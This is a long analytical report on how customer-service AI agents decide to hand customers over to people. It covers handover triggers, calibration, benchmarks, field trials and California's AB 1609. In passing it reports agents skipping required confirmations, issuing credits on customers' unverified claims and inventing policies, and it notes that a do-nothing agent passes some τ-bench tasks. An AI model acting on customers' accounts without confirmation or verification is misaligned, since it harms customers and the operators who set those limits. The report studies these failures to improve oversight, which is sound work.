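Some live systems also hold back requests for a person. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system for customers of a financial platform. Its model chooses between answering, asking a clarifying question and handing over, but fixed code makes the final decision on a handover. The code counts clarifying questions and requests for a person, and a single keyword in one message is not enough to trigger a handover. This limits needless transfers and makes the rule easy to audit. It may also mean that a customer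 has to ask more than once, and the paper does not give the number of requests needed. Handing over after one plain request is better, with the counters reserved for less certain signs.

The main errors that phone menus count are no-match events, which never occur with a language model because it always has a reply. Silence still occurs, at least on the phone, but the operator has to count something else to decide when to escalate.

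An AI agent could decide when to hand over by counting how often the customer repeats a request. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a policy under which a handover is due once the customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, in any wording. Complaints that the problem remains unsolved also count, but messages that add a condition, a new question or information that changes the situation do not. This is close to the old phone-menu rule of three failed answers, except that it counts the customer's repetitions instead of the recogniser's failures.

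The exception can produce harsh results. In one of their examples, a customer asks for a refund for a blender that never came. The AI agent tells the customer to check the tracking, which shows that someone signed for the parcel, and the customer asks again for the refund. The AI agent then suggests asking the neighbours, which the customer does before asking a third time. Under the policy no handover is due, because the signature turned a lost parcel into a disputed delivery. But the customer has asked three times and done two errands, and many companies would want a person to step in by then.

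Wu and colleagues' count of clarifying questions is simpler, since the model can ask them but the code limits how many. However, their counters reset when the conversation changes subject. This keeps old problems from affecting new ones, but a customer who switches back and forth between two subjects may never reach a limit, as in VoiceXML menus.

Software can also count the model's own actions. In *Agentic Metacognition*, a second program watches the AI agent and hands over to a human when, for example, the agent has called the same function with the same details three times or has taken unusually long. This trigger is sensible but has almost no evidence behind it. The success rate rose from 76% of 512 runs without the monitor to 84% of 517 runs with it, but only three monitored runs ended in a handover, one of which counted as a success, so handovers cannot explain the 39 fewer failures.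 The average unmonitored run also lasted about ten millionths of a second, too short for a language model to have done anything, so the runs were presumably simulations.

### Confidence and listed topics

A speech recogniser's score measures how well a sound matched a phrase. A voice system that transcribes speech before passing it to a language model still has that score, and a low value is a good reason to check what the caller said. But the score does not measure whether the model's answer is right.

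The operator can ask the model how sure it is, but the answer needs correcting before it is used as a probability. In tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini implied an expected accuracy of 80%, and its actual accuracy was 78%. The two figures were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The model was 38 percentage points too cautious in some groups of loan applications and 27 points too confident in some groups of decisions about toxic comments.

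The operator therefore has to correct the model's stated certainty separately for each topic, much as Chu-Carroll and Carpenter fitted a separate curve to each department's calls. The operator collects conversations in which people have checked the answer, groups them by topic and stated certainty, and replaces each stated figure with the share of answers that were right. Suppose the model stated 90% certainty on 200 refund questions and got 140 right. Its chance of failure on such questions is about 30%, give or take 6 points. Under the break-even rule, with the costs used earlier, the AI agent should keep those customers if a failure does $10 of harm and transfer them if it does $50. Using the stated 90% would put the chance of failure at 10%, which is only just at the threshold for $50 of harm. The operator has to redo the correction whenever it changes the model.

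AI agents, like phone menus, still have a list of topics that always go to a person. Customers no longer have to find the right menu option, but the software has to recognise the topic from whatever they write. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built at the British bank NatWest. It chats with customers who report suspicious payments and sorts each case into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, so that the right team can take it. Its prompt has separate sections for the model's role, standards of behaviour, order of questions and prohibitions. A second language model checks for signs that the chat should stop, such as the customer wanting to end it or seeming vulnerable. It then guides the customer to another route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team.

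Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall above 90% for these handovers. (Precision is the share of handovers that were warranted, and recall is the share of warranted handovers that took place.) The bank's testing had three parts, and the handover figures come from only one of them:

| What the bank tested | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases into types | About 3,000 conversations with synthetic customers, which a language model played using old phone transcripts | 20.0% to 30.6% more accurate than the old phone menu, depending on the model |
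| Sorting cases into types | Bank experts chatting with the system by hand | 16.0% more accurate than the old phone menu |
| Deciding when to hand over | A set of trigger phrases | Precision and recall above 90% |

The claim about sorting rests on 3,000 synthetic conversations, and the claim about handover rests on scripted phrases. None of the results came from live customers, and Atreya and colleagues do not say how many phrases they used. Scripted phrases are an easy test because they contain the signs that the designers thought of. A frightened customer may use none of them, just as most of Chu-Carroll and Carpenter's callers never named the department they needed. The sorting results also suggest caution, since the gain with real people was only about half the best gain with synthetic ones.

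The bank's system blocks messages that are not in English, as a defence against manipulation. But a fraud victim writing in another language should trigger a handover, with an interpreter if possible. If the new route is a phone number, a customer in distress also has to start again in another queue. Under Mazza and Levi's definition, giving someone a number to ring is not a handover.

Frustration is also hard to judge consistently. When experts and a language model answered the same yes-or-no questions about NatWest conversations, they agreed in 79% to 92% of cases on objective questions, such as whether the statements were accurate, but in only about 60% on empathy and frustration. Random answers would agree half the time. A frustration classifier is therefore better used as one signal among several than as the only safeguard.

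### Promises, account actions and wrong answers

A phone menu can cancel a policy only if someone built that option and its confirmation step. An AI agent decides when to call a function, and it can promise actions that none of its functions can carry out.

In simulated conversations, Purwar and Choudhary found that AI agents asked for confirmation before 16% to 27% of the steps that required it in telecom and 36% to 49% in retail, depending on the set-up and on which language model did the grading. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so current ones probably do better, and the grading was unreliable. Still, an operator should not rely on the model for this. Whatever the model does, a cancellation function can refuse to run until the customer has confirmed in a separate message, and a refund function can pass anything above a set amount to a representative.

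The function that issues a credit should also look up the facts. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents at an imaginary bank with about 700 documents on its products and procedures. In one task, a customer whose dispute was still under review claimed that the bank had approved all her disputes and asked for the money. Many of the agents went ahead without checking. Trusting customers' claims in this way accounted for about 4% of the failures. A credit function that checked the dispute's status would have rejected the request, and the rejection could trigger a handover.

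Promises are harder to control because they are only text. Wu and colleagues restrict what the model can write by having it select an article from the company's knowledge base, which the software then uses to build the reply. This leaves the model little room to invent a policy, but it can still choose the wrong article. In an early test on 309 customer questions, the search step placed the right article among its first 50 results 97% of the time. After a second sorting step, the right article ranked first only 56% of the time. The model then picked the right one in 81% of cases. Replacing the model with GPT-4o changed that figure by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the search limited the system more than the model did.

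One customer wrote that an asset had disappeared after a transfer between two accounts, and the system chose an article that was too specific. Such a reply can be accurate and still be the wrong answer. After Wu and colleagues retrained the model on 117 corrected mistakes, it asked this customer a question instead. With both the retraining and a better sorting step, the share of test conversations in which every reply was acceptable rose from 86.5% to 92.5%. However, none of the corrections concerned a handover, and they did not measure handover accuracy separately.

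The other approach is to check each reply before the customer sees it. NatWest's filter spotted invented content with more than 95% accuracy on a prepared set of good and bad replies. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on good and bad replies alike, and that one live reply in a hundred contains an invention. In 10,000 replies, it would catch 95 of the 100 inventions and flag 495 good replies, so about five flags in six would be false alarms. That is acceptable if a flag makes the model rewrite the reply from its sources, and the customer is handed over only if the second attempt fails too. Handing over at the first flag would transfer 590 customers to staff to catch 95 mistakes.

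A filter that checks for made-up information will tend to pass accurate replies that address the wrong problem. Catching these requires comparing the reply with what the customer asked, or checking later whether the customer contacted the company again.

### Missed and needless handovers

Here is an invented month of 1,000 conversations, of which 100 warranted a handover:

| | Customer needed a person | Customer did not | Total |
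|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent handed over | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| AI agent kept the customer | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The AI agent handed over 120 conversations, of which 80 needed a human, so its precision is 67%. It handed over 80 of the 100 conversations that needed a human, so its recall is 80%. It made the right decision in 94% of conversations, but an AI agent that never handed anyone over would be right in 90%.

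The two kinds of mistake have different costs. With the costs used earlier, each of the 40 needless handovers wastes $5.61. Each of the 20 missed ones wastes $0.30 of automated steps and does whatever harm follows from the failure. Compare this AI agent with a more cautious one that hands over 250 customers, including 95 of the 100 who need it:

| | Hands over 120 | Hands over 250 |
|---|---|---|
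| Missed handovers | 20 | 5 |
| Needless handovers | 40 | 155 |
| Precision | 67% | 38% |
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Cost of mistakes if a miss does $10 of harm | $430 | $921 |
| Cost of mistakes if a miss does $500 of harm | $10,230 | $3,371 |

The cautious AI agent is better when a missed handover causes more than about $43 of harm. A precision of 38% is therefore poor for balance enquiries but reasonable for stolen cards. These figures don't account for the longer queues that extra handovers cause.

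Precision also depends on the mix of customers. Suppose half of NatWest's trigger phrases called for a handover and half did not, and the detector had 90% precision and recall. It would flag 10% of the customers who did not need a handover. If only 2% of live customers needed one, the detector would still catch 90% of them, but its precision would fall to about 16%. Recall carries over from a test to live use much better than precision, provided that the test cases resemble the real ones.

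Mazza and Levi split the judgement of each conversation into two questions. One language model reads the whole conversation and decides whether a handover was warranted. Another call reads only the AI agent's last reply and decides whether it handed the customer over. Ordinary code then compares the two answers, which places the conversation in one of the table's four cells. A single verdict of "handled correctly" or "handled wrongly" would mix missed handovers with needless ones.

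Splitting the question into smaller ones also helps weaker models. On 286 test conversations, the small GPT-5.4-nano was right 56% of the time when it had to give a single verdict, barely better than guessing, and 82% of the time with split questions and some automatic tuning of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 95%. The inexpensive DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 91% with the split questions, ahead of GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort with the single question (89%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (78%). Mazza and Levi estimate that the split version costs about a 46th as much to run as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another automated method did slightly better than theirs with the two weakest models, so the exact technique matters less than splitting the question.

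Mazza and Levi built the test set to be balanced, with about 70 conversations in each of the four cells, but live traffic is far from balanced. If a judge wrongly decides that 5% of the customers who didn't need a person should have had one, that adds 43 false misses to the 20 real ones in the invented month. The operator can use such a judge to find conversations worth reading, but people should read the supposed misses before anyone reports a recall figure.

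### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known tests of customer service AI agents are τ-bench and its successors, which give a model a policy, a set of functions and a simulated customer. They are poor evidence of whether models transfer customers when the policy requires it. The original τ-bench compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one, and sometimes checks for a required piece of text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an AI agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, because refusing an ineligible request leaves the database unchanged. If a transfer changes no records either, this scoring cannot distinguish a correct transfer from doing nothing. Later revisions fixed some faults, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports that others remain, including unsolvable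 tasks and a scoring method that overrates some models.

Shi and colleagues' banking tasks are much harder. The best score on a single attempt was 25.5%, and the best share of tasks solved in all four of four attempts was 13.4%. Even when given every relevant document, the best model solved 39.7%. These were models of late 2025, so the numbers will be out of date. The drop between one attempt and four matters most for handover, because it means two customers with the same problem could get different treatment.

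Newer tests count a justified transfer as a success, so they need a reliable way to decide whether a transfer was justified. Purwar and Choudhary used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges and found that both gave inconsistent verdicts. In several telecom conversations, the AI agent correctly identified that a PIN had locked the customer's SIM card, which it could not fix, and transferred her. The judge passed some of these conversations because a transfer was the best available outcome, but failed others that were almost identical because the AI agent had not solved the problem itself. GPT-5's pass rates were also up to 17 points higher than GPT-4.1's. Adding to the judge's instructions that locked SIM cards must go to staff resolved two of the disputed cases but left three unresolved.

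*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 17 models by researchers at Dialpad, a business phone company. They built 500 scenarios from about 350,000 real support transcripts. A conversation that ended in an appropriate transfer could pass, but only if the model followed the procedure closely and invented no actions. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 34% of the scenarios according to the strictest of five judges and 59% according to the most lenient. The judges' average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

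Checking the system's log gives more consistent results than asking a judge, but they are less informative. The log can show that a transfer happened, but not whether the customer needed it. Laskar and colleagues' automatic check tested whether the AI agent had called the required functions and ended the conversation. The small model Ministral 8B passed this check 87% of the time, but the judges passed only 11% of the same conversations on average.

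An operator can avoid most of this dispute by deciding before the test which conversations should be transferred. It can write staged conversations, half of which should go to staff under its policy, and count the transfers in the log. If the AI agent transfers all of 60 staged customers who report a stolen card, the rule of three puts its highest plausible miss rate for customers like them at about 5%. The staged customers should describe the theft in words taken from real transcripts, including those in which the customer never mentions a card.

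## Field evidence on AI agents that replace phone menus and staff

Tests with staged customers can show whether an AI agent makes the transfers its operator wants, but not how real customers react to it. A few studies have followed real customers, and the most useful ones compare the AI agent with the service it replaced.

### A voice AI in place of a phone menu

*Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines call length, demand for representatives and complaints at a large telecommunications company that replaced its IVR phone menu with a voice AI. The study was a natural experiment, meaning that the company made the change for its own reasons.

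At first, callers spent longer with the new system and more of them wanted a representative. Both effects faded, while complaints fell and stayed lower. A manager who judged the system by its containment rate would probably have thought it was failing early on, even though customers were already complaining less. Cutting staff at launch would have left fewer representatives just as more callers wanted one.

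Part of the improvement came from learning. On simple requests, complaints fell among both new and experienced users of the voice AI, while on complex ones they fell as customers gained experience with it. The drop was larger for older customers and for those who had used the old menu heavily. Older participants in Delude's study did badly with phone menus, so older customers may have had the most to gain from the menu's removal.

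Speech-recognition failures raised both complaints and demand for representatives. Callers notice these failures because the machine misunderstands them or asks again. The system predates AI agents that can invent a policy, so the study provides no evidence about such mistakes. The company didn't assign callers to the two systems at random, so other changes at the time could have affected the results.

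Li and Liu (2021), in *Does Voice-based AI Improve Call Center Operational Performance?*, also studied a telecoms call centre before and after it introduced a voice AI. The average call got longer, and the number of incoming calls per day did not change significantly. Luning Liu worked on both studies, and their data may come from the same company, so the two studies may not be independent evidence.

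### The randomised trial on Taobao

The Taobao trial by Wang and colleagues, a different team, is stronger evidence because Alibaba assigned workers at random. It also tested an AI agent built on a large language model. The agent handled only standard issues, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats. The 302 workers who supervised it handled all their other chats themselves. The table compares their results with those of the 345 workers who had no AI agent.

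| Chats | Length | Repeat contact within seven days | Customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard issues, AI agent first | About a sixth shorter | No significant change | 0.41 lower |
| All other chats | 1.8% shorter | No significant change | 0.09 higher |
| Every chat together | 3.2% shorter | No significant change | No significant change |

The other chats probably improved because supervising the AI agent took less effort than answering customers directly, so workers switched away from those chats less often. Some of the benefit therefore went to customers who never dealt with the AI agent.

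The repeat-contact result for standard issues is less reassuring than the table suggests. Repeat contact rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 5.2. When Wang and colleagues analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. Even without an AI agent, customers came back about the same issue after 43% of all chats.

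In a matched sample of 11,069 chats from the trial, the AI agent finished 35% alone and a worker took over the other 65%, even though Alibaba had already selected the issues as suitable for automation. Ratings did not measurably fall when software triggered the handover because the AI agent couldn't handle the issue. They fell by 0.52 points when a worker chose to step in, and by 0.93 when software flagged a frustrated customer.

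A containment rate would count the chats that the AI agent finished alone as successes. These chats were about 48% shorter than similar chats with a person (a coefficient of −0.646 on a logarithmic scale). Customers came back about as often as after a chat with a person but rated the service 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues think, plausibly, that the AI agent's style of conversation explains the lower ratings. But customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer would not have come back either, and only about one chat in six received a rating. The comparisons by type of handover rely on matching similar chats, so they are weaker evidence than the randomised results in the table.

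The trial ran for 17 days in August 2024, and Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after it ended. The trial therefore cannot show whether customers got used to the AI agent, as the telecom company's callers did with the voice AI. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 65% figure is probably out of date.

Wang and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment by Zhang and Narayandas on AI-assisted chat, in which AI helped in some chats but did poorly when customers needed the company to fix an earlier failure. That supports sending customers who return with the same problem to a person sooner.

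### Why people avoid a chatbot that may pass them on

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, began with a survey of 400 people who each described a recent contact with a chatbot or a representative. They ran it in two waves:

| What respondents reported | Chatbot | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
| Had the request resolved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
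| Average satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.2 | 3.1 |

These figures rely on people's memories of single contacts, and people may take different problems to each channel, so the chatbot may not be the only cause of the gap in resolution. Trying a chatbot first can still make sense at these rates. Horvitz and Paek's rule for saving callers' time applies here too, with the length of the representative's call added to the wait. With a 38% success rate, a five-minute wait and a seven-and-a-half-minute call, the chatbot is worth trying if it takes less than about 4 minutes 45 seconds.

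The experiments tested whether people choose this way. In the first, 597 participants chose between a representative, who had a queue but always solved the problem, and a chatbot, which had no queue but might fail and send them to a queue for a representative. Each participant made 33 choices with the times and success rates on screen, then had to sit through three of the options they had chosen. Their pay was fixed, so choosing the quicker option let them finish sooner for the same money.

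In the short version, each stage lasted about 20 seconds. A representative took 40 seconds in all, and a chatbot with a 75% success rate averaged 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 30 seconds. The long version doubled these times.

Where the chatbot would have saved time, the share of people who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points below what time-saving alone predicts. Much of that gap comes from what Kagan and colleagues call "gatekeeper aversion", which has two parts:

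- **Dislike of being passed on.** With no labels and no uncertainty, people chose the two-stage option in about 4.4 of every 11 decisions, against 5.5 if they had cared only about time.
- **Dislike of uncertainty.** Use fell further when the second stage became a matter of chance.

Kagan and colleagues treat dislike of machines as separate from gatekeeper aversion, though it can add to it. Labeling the options "chatbot" and "live agent" lowered chatbot use by up to 10 more points, but this was statistically significant only with the longer times.

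In a separate test, 100 participants chose between two-stage processes that were identical except that one started with a human and the other with a chatbot. The human was chosen by 49 of them. So most of the reluctance came from the prospect of a transfer, not from the machine. That prospect may also explain why some callers press 0 at the first menu. Chatbot use dropped by another 7 points when research assistants played the representative in live chats, so people may dislike machines somewhat more in real service than the labels alone suggest.

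The second experiment compared remedies:

| Remedy | Effect with short times | Effect with long times |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot admits when it can't help, instead of always offering a solution | Use rose by 5 to 10 points where the chatbot was faster | No significant effect |
| The screen shows the average total time for each option | No significant effect | Use rose by up to 20 points |

People also chose the chatbot more often when the wait after its failure was shorter. Kagan and colleagues modeled a queue in which customers the chatbot had failed to help waited 10% less than those who went straight to a representative. This cut staffing costs by up to 14.7%, and all three remedies together cut them by up to 19.7%. These savings come from a model with 20-second service times, and no company has yet reported them. The abstract of the later journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse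 to Service Chatbots?*, leaves out the remedies and stresses that a company adding a chatbot has to rethink its staffing and queues.

The first remedy matters most for AI agents, because a language model that always has a reply behaves like the chatbot that always offers a solution. But participants always found out when the chatbot had failed and then reached someone who solved the problem, neither of which is guaranteed for real customers. Real customers may also be right to avoid a transfer for reasons other than the time it takes, such as having to explain a bereavement twice.

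### Commonwealth Bank's 2,000 calls

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line to find out what callers wanted and direct them to a specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bot also checked callers' identities and gave out balances. In late July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs. It said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, as MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable* reported.

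The union called the claim a lie. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union says management admitted it had not allowed for a rise in calls lasting months.

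Both sides' figures could have been right. If a bot handles 2,000 calls a week but total calls rise by more than that, representatives are still busier than before. To measure the bot's effect, the bank needed to compare the number of calls reaching staff with the number that would have reached them without it. It could have estimated the second number by sending a random share of callers straight to staff.

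The 2,000 calls a week were also less than 1% of the total, as the bank's contact centre takes about 50,000 phone calls a day, according to Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*. Ordinary variation between weeks could easily hide a change that small. If each call was a three-minute balance check, the 2,000 would have taken 100 hours of staff time, or the work of three or four people who each spend 30 hours a week on the phone.

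The bot could have saved more by checking identities before a representative picked up. Saving ten seconds on each of 300,000 calls would free about 830 hours, the work of nearly 28 people. (The call lengths, working hours and ten seconds are invented.) Counting avoided calls leaves out this saving, so Suhm preferred to measure representatives' time.

The bank also timed the cuts poorly, announcing them about a month after the launch. At the telecom company, demand for representatives rose during the early period. ITPro sensibly concluded that companies should wait a few months before making staff redundant.

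By July 2026, Tarre reports, the bank had expanded its automation with a new platform, built with Microsoft, that handles more than two million conversations a month by voice and message. The software answers simple questions from public information, follows a fixed process for fraud disputes, and sends customers who seem vulnerable, along with the context, to a specialist. The bank says about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved "end to end" within the messaging channel. Unless the bank checked whether those customers later phoned, the figure may be close to a containment rate.

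The bank kept cutting jobs after the reversal. By September 2026, the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts that year, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank said more than 500 of those affected had moved to other roles. The cuts the article describes fell mainly on technology staff, so they are weak evidence of whether AI can do the call centre's work.

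### Klarna and other company figures

Information Age reported in 2025 that Klarna, whose AI assistant took over customer chats in early 2024, had later rehired some of its human customer service staff. The rehiring suggests that Klarna had kept too few people, but it does not show whether the assistant served customers badly. Klarna might also have rehired because demand grew or because it had cut too many staff at the start.

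Figures from companies are also hard to compare with each other. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, from the UN's telecoms agency (ITU), describes a voice system at Hubei Telecom in China that was working in 18 common types of conversation by June 2025. It transferred less than 10% of complex conversations to staff, far below the 65% on Taobao. Hubei Telecom may have had a better system or easier calls, or it may have made transfers harder to get. Only a check on what happened to the customers who stayed with the machine could show which explanation is right.

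Surveys show what annoys customers but rarely compare one system with another. The consultants behind the National Rage Study, writing in Contact Center Pipeline (2025), report that 43% of consumers have yelled at a service employee or an IVR. They say trouble reaching a human remains one of the most common causes of rage, and that AI systems are beginning to repeat the faults of phone menus. That is plausible, but the 43% covers all customer service, so it doesn't show whether AI agents have made service better or worse.

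### Harm to customers

| Evidence | What it compares | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom voice AI | The voice AI and the menu it replaced, without random assignment | Call length, demand for staff, complaints |
| Taobao trial | Workers with and without the AI agent, at random | Chat length, repeat contact, ratings |
| Kagan and colleagues' experiments | Versions of the same choice, at random | Which option people pick |
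| Kagan and colleagues' survey | Different people's memories of chatbots and staff | Resolution and satisfaction, as customers saw them |
| Commonwealth Bank | No control group | Calls avoided, conversations resolved in one channel |
| Hubei Telecom | No control group | Share transferred |

None of this evidence measures the money customers lost, the deadlines they missed or the wrong answers they acted on. Complaints and repeat contact are the closest measures, but both depend on the customer finding out that something went wrong.

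A trial could measure harm directly. If representatives gave 1 customer in 200 a costly wrong answer and an AI agent gave 1 in 100 such an answer, a trial would need about 4,700 customers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 1 and 2 in 1,000, it would need about 23,500 per group. The Taobao trial had 11,507 chats on standard issues in one group and 15,962 in the other, so a large operator could easily manage the first comparison, even after allowing for the tendency of chats with the same worker to be alike.

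The operator should assign customers, not workers, to the two groups, because someone who gives up on a chat may phone and reach a different team. Reviewers could check a sample of answers from both groups against the company's records. The operator could also follow every customer's account for about a month and count the late fees, refused claims and unblocked cards in each group, including customers who never contacted it again.

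## Laws that guarantee access to a human

In September 2026 the governor of California signed Assembly Bill 1609, which gives customers of large companies a legal right to reach a person when they ask for one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It sets a time limit for acting on the customer's request, one of the oldest handover triggers.

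### What the California law requires

The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to companies with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the United States and protects people whose account address is in California. Although the bill's subject is "customer service chatbots", the right to reach a human also applies on phone lines, including those with old touch-tone menus.

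Suppose a Californian notices a card payment she did not make, and opens a chat with her bank at noon on a Tuesday:

1. An AI agent answers. If a reasonable person would probably take it for a human, the bank has to tell her that it isn't one.
2. At 12:04 she writes that she wants to speak to a person. The bank has to provide a simple way to ask, and commonly understood commands, menu choices or spoken requests are enough.
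3. The bank then has to make a good-faith effort to connect her with a representative by 12:19. Alternatively, it can give her a specific appointment within one business day.
4. Once a representative has answered, the bank has to try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and all her waits together, including queues for other staff, under an hour.

The combined limit in the last step is better designed than the IRS's reported average wait, which restarts at each transfer. The appointment in the third step is a weaker protection. The text appears to let the company choose between a connection and an appointment, and it doesn't distinguish urgent requests from routine ones. A bank could therefore comply by offering this customer a call on Wednesday, while the thief still has her card details.

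"Good faith" has a generous definition. A company meets the standard if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable methods that it designed to achieve compliance. It also escapes liability for unforeseen events beyond its reasonable control, emergencies and IT outages. Other exemptions remove whole groups of contacts:

- Phone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's own service rules.
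- Hospitals, for nearly everything to do with care, appointments and billing.
- Credit reporting agencies.
- Lines that serve only employees or other businesses.
- Emails, web forms and voicemails, which do not start the 15-minute clock.

The widow who called her late husband's phone company might therefore have no right to speak to a person under this law, if the company meets the regulator's rules.

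Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Based on Gartner's median cost, a company saves at most about $13.50 by ignoring a request for a person. If a court counts each ignored request as a separate violation, a $10,000 penalty outweighs that saving when the company expects to pay it for more than about one in 740 ignored requests. The penalties are large enough to matter, so their effect depends mainly on whether prosecutors can find out that a company ignored requests.

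### From five minutes to fifteen

Rick Chavez Zbur, the Democratic assemblymember who wrote the bill, got the idea after waiting on the phone for hours to get a basic prescription from a pharmacy, according to GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent*. His first version gave companies five minutes to connect callers to a person. Lobbyists at one point asked for an hour, and Zbur settled on 15 minutes.

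| Version (2026) | Time to reach a person | Longest single hold | Total hold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | $10,000 per violation, for a pattern of violations |
| April | 15 minutes, or later if the customer prefers | 15 minutes | 1 hour | $10,000 per violation |
| Early June | 15 minutes, or an appointment, normally within an hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour | $5,000, then $10,000 |
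| Final | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | 15 minutes | 1 hour | $5,000, then $10,000 |

The appointment rule probably changed more than the time limit, though the move from five minutes to 15 got most of the attention. In April, customers could choose a later time if they preferred. By the end, the company could comply by giving customers appointments instead of answering anyone within 15 minutes.

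Zbur defended the 15 minutes by saying that someone who calls during a lunch hour should be able to finish the call before the hour ends. The limit on later waiting does not guarantee that, because an hour on hold would take up the whole break.

A 15-minute limit does require fewer staff than a five-minute limit. In the earlier Erlang C example, 12 representatives receive 115 calls an hour and 24% of callers wait more than 15 minutes. A thirteenth representative would cut that share to about 1.4%. Reducing the share who wait more than five minutes to the same level would take 15 representatives, about 15% more than 13.

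Customers would probably have preferred the shorter limit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the June version, quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only about one in seven or eight of all respondents would wait 11 minutes or more. These are stated preferences, and people with a serious problem will wait longer, but the answers suggest that many callers would hang up before a 15-minute limit expired.

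The bill also lost its means of checking compliance. Zbur's January outline called for companies to track their performance. The March version replaced this with a complaint-handling process, and the final text contains neither. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a March submission from a libertarian think tank that opposed the bill's time limits, warned that prosecutors would have to rely on consumer complaints rather than verified response times. This criticism applies at least as well to the final law. Prosecutors can still demand a company's records in a lawsuit, but they first need a reason to sue.

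### Arguments over a legal time limit

The Communications Workers of America, a union that sponsored the bill, argued that callers get stuck in loops of scripted replies and that automation threatens its members' jobs. The threat to jobs gives the union an interest in more staffed calls, whether or not customers need them. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) stressed delays in getting medicines, health care and utility services, but the exemptions for hospitals and some utilities excluded some of those services.

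The writer Cory Doctorow makes the most general case for the law in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* (2026), arguing that companies mostly use AI for tasks they do not care about doing well. This is too sweeping, since complaints fell at the telecommunications company that replaced its phone menu with a voice AI. Still, a company that counts only its own costs can gain when a customer gives up, and competition does not always correct this, so there is a reasonable case for a legal minimum.

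Business groups made several objections, some of which the amendments answered.

Business groups feared that time limits would make staff rush. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, gave the example of a caller who claims to be a dead customer's executor and wants to move a pension. Checking the death, the caller's identity and the legal documents takes time, and a hurried representative might let a fraudster through. This was a serious objection to a limit of ten minutes' total hold time, but it is much weaker against an hour, particularly since the limit covers waiting and not the conversation. Managers could still respond to a long queue by pushing staff to end calls early. Counting repeat contacts would help to reveal this.

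A single limit on waiting times cannot suit every company. Manufacturers told legislators that their calls come in bursts, for example when a product fails, and that a fixed limit would make them pay for idle staff. Small teams would also find the limit harder to meet. If three bereavement specialists were as busy as the 13 representatives in the example above, about a third of their callers would wait more than 15 minutes. A company could meet the limit by merging the specialists into the general queue, which would shorten waits but send more callers to someone who cannot help. The option of an appointment removes most of this pressure, but it would be safer if it excluded urgent topics such as stolen cards.

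Guaranteeing access to a human could raise companies' costs. CX Foundation (2026), a trade publication, reports a Gartner warning that such laws could raise demand for staffed contacts by as much as 30% over two years. That figure is for a wave of laws, not for California's alone. Some of the extra contacts would come from people who previously gave up, whom the law is meant to serve. A national company could measure the effect by applying the new rules only to customers with California addresses and comparing them with customers elsewhere, though many companies will find it simpler to change the service for everyone.

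Internet Works, a lobby group for mid-sized technology companies, objected that a free app and a paid subscription would face identical rules. The legislature had already dealt with most of this objection by defining "services" as ones that customers pay for. But the definition clumsily excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option", which could lead to disputes over whether the law covers people who pay for an upgraded version of a free app.

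Internet Works also argued that the duty would push companies to replace AI agents with static help pages. This is unlikely under the final text, because the duty would still apply to a company that removed its chatbot but answered customers by phone or live chat. The law also lets an AI agent try to help first, provided that the customer can ask for a person during the conversation.

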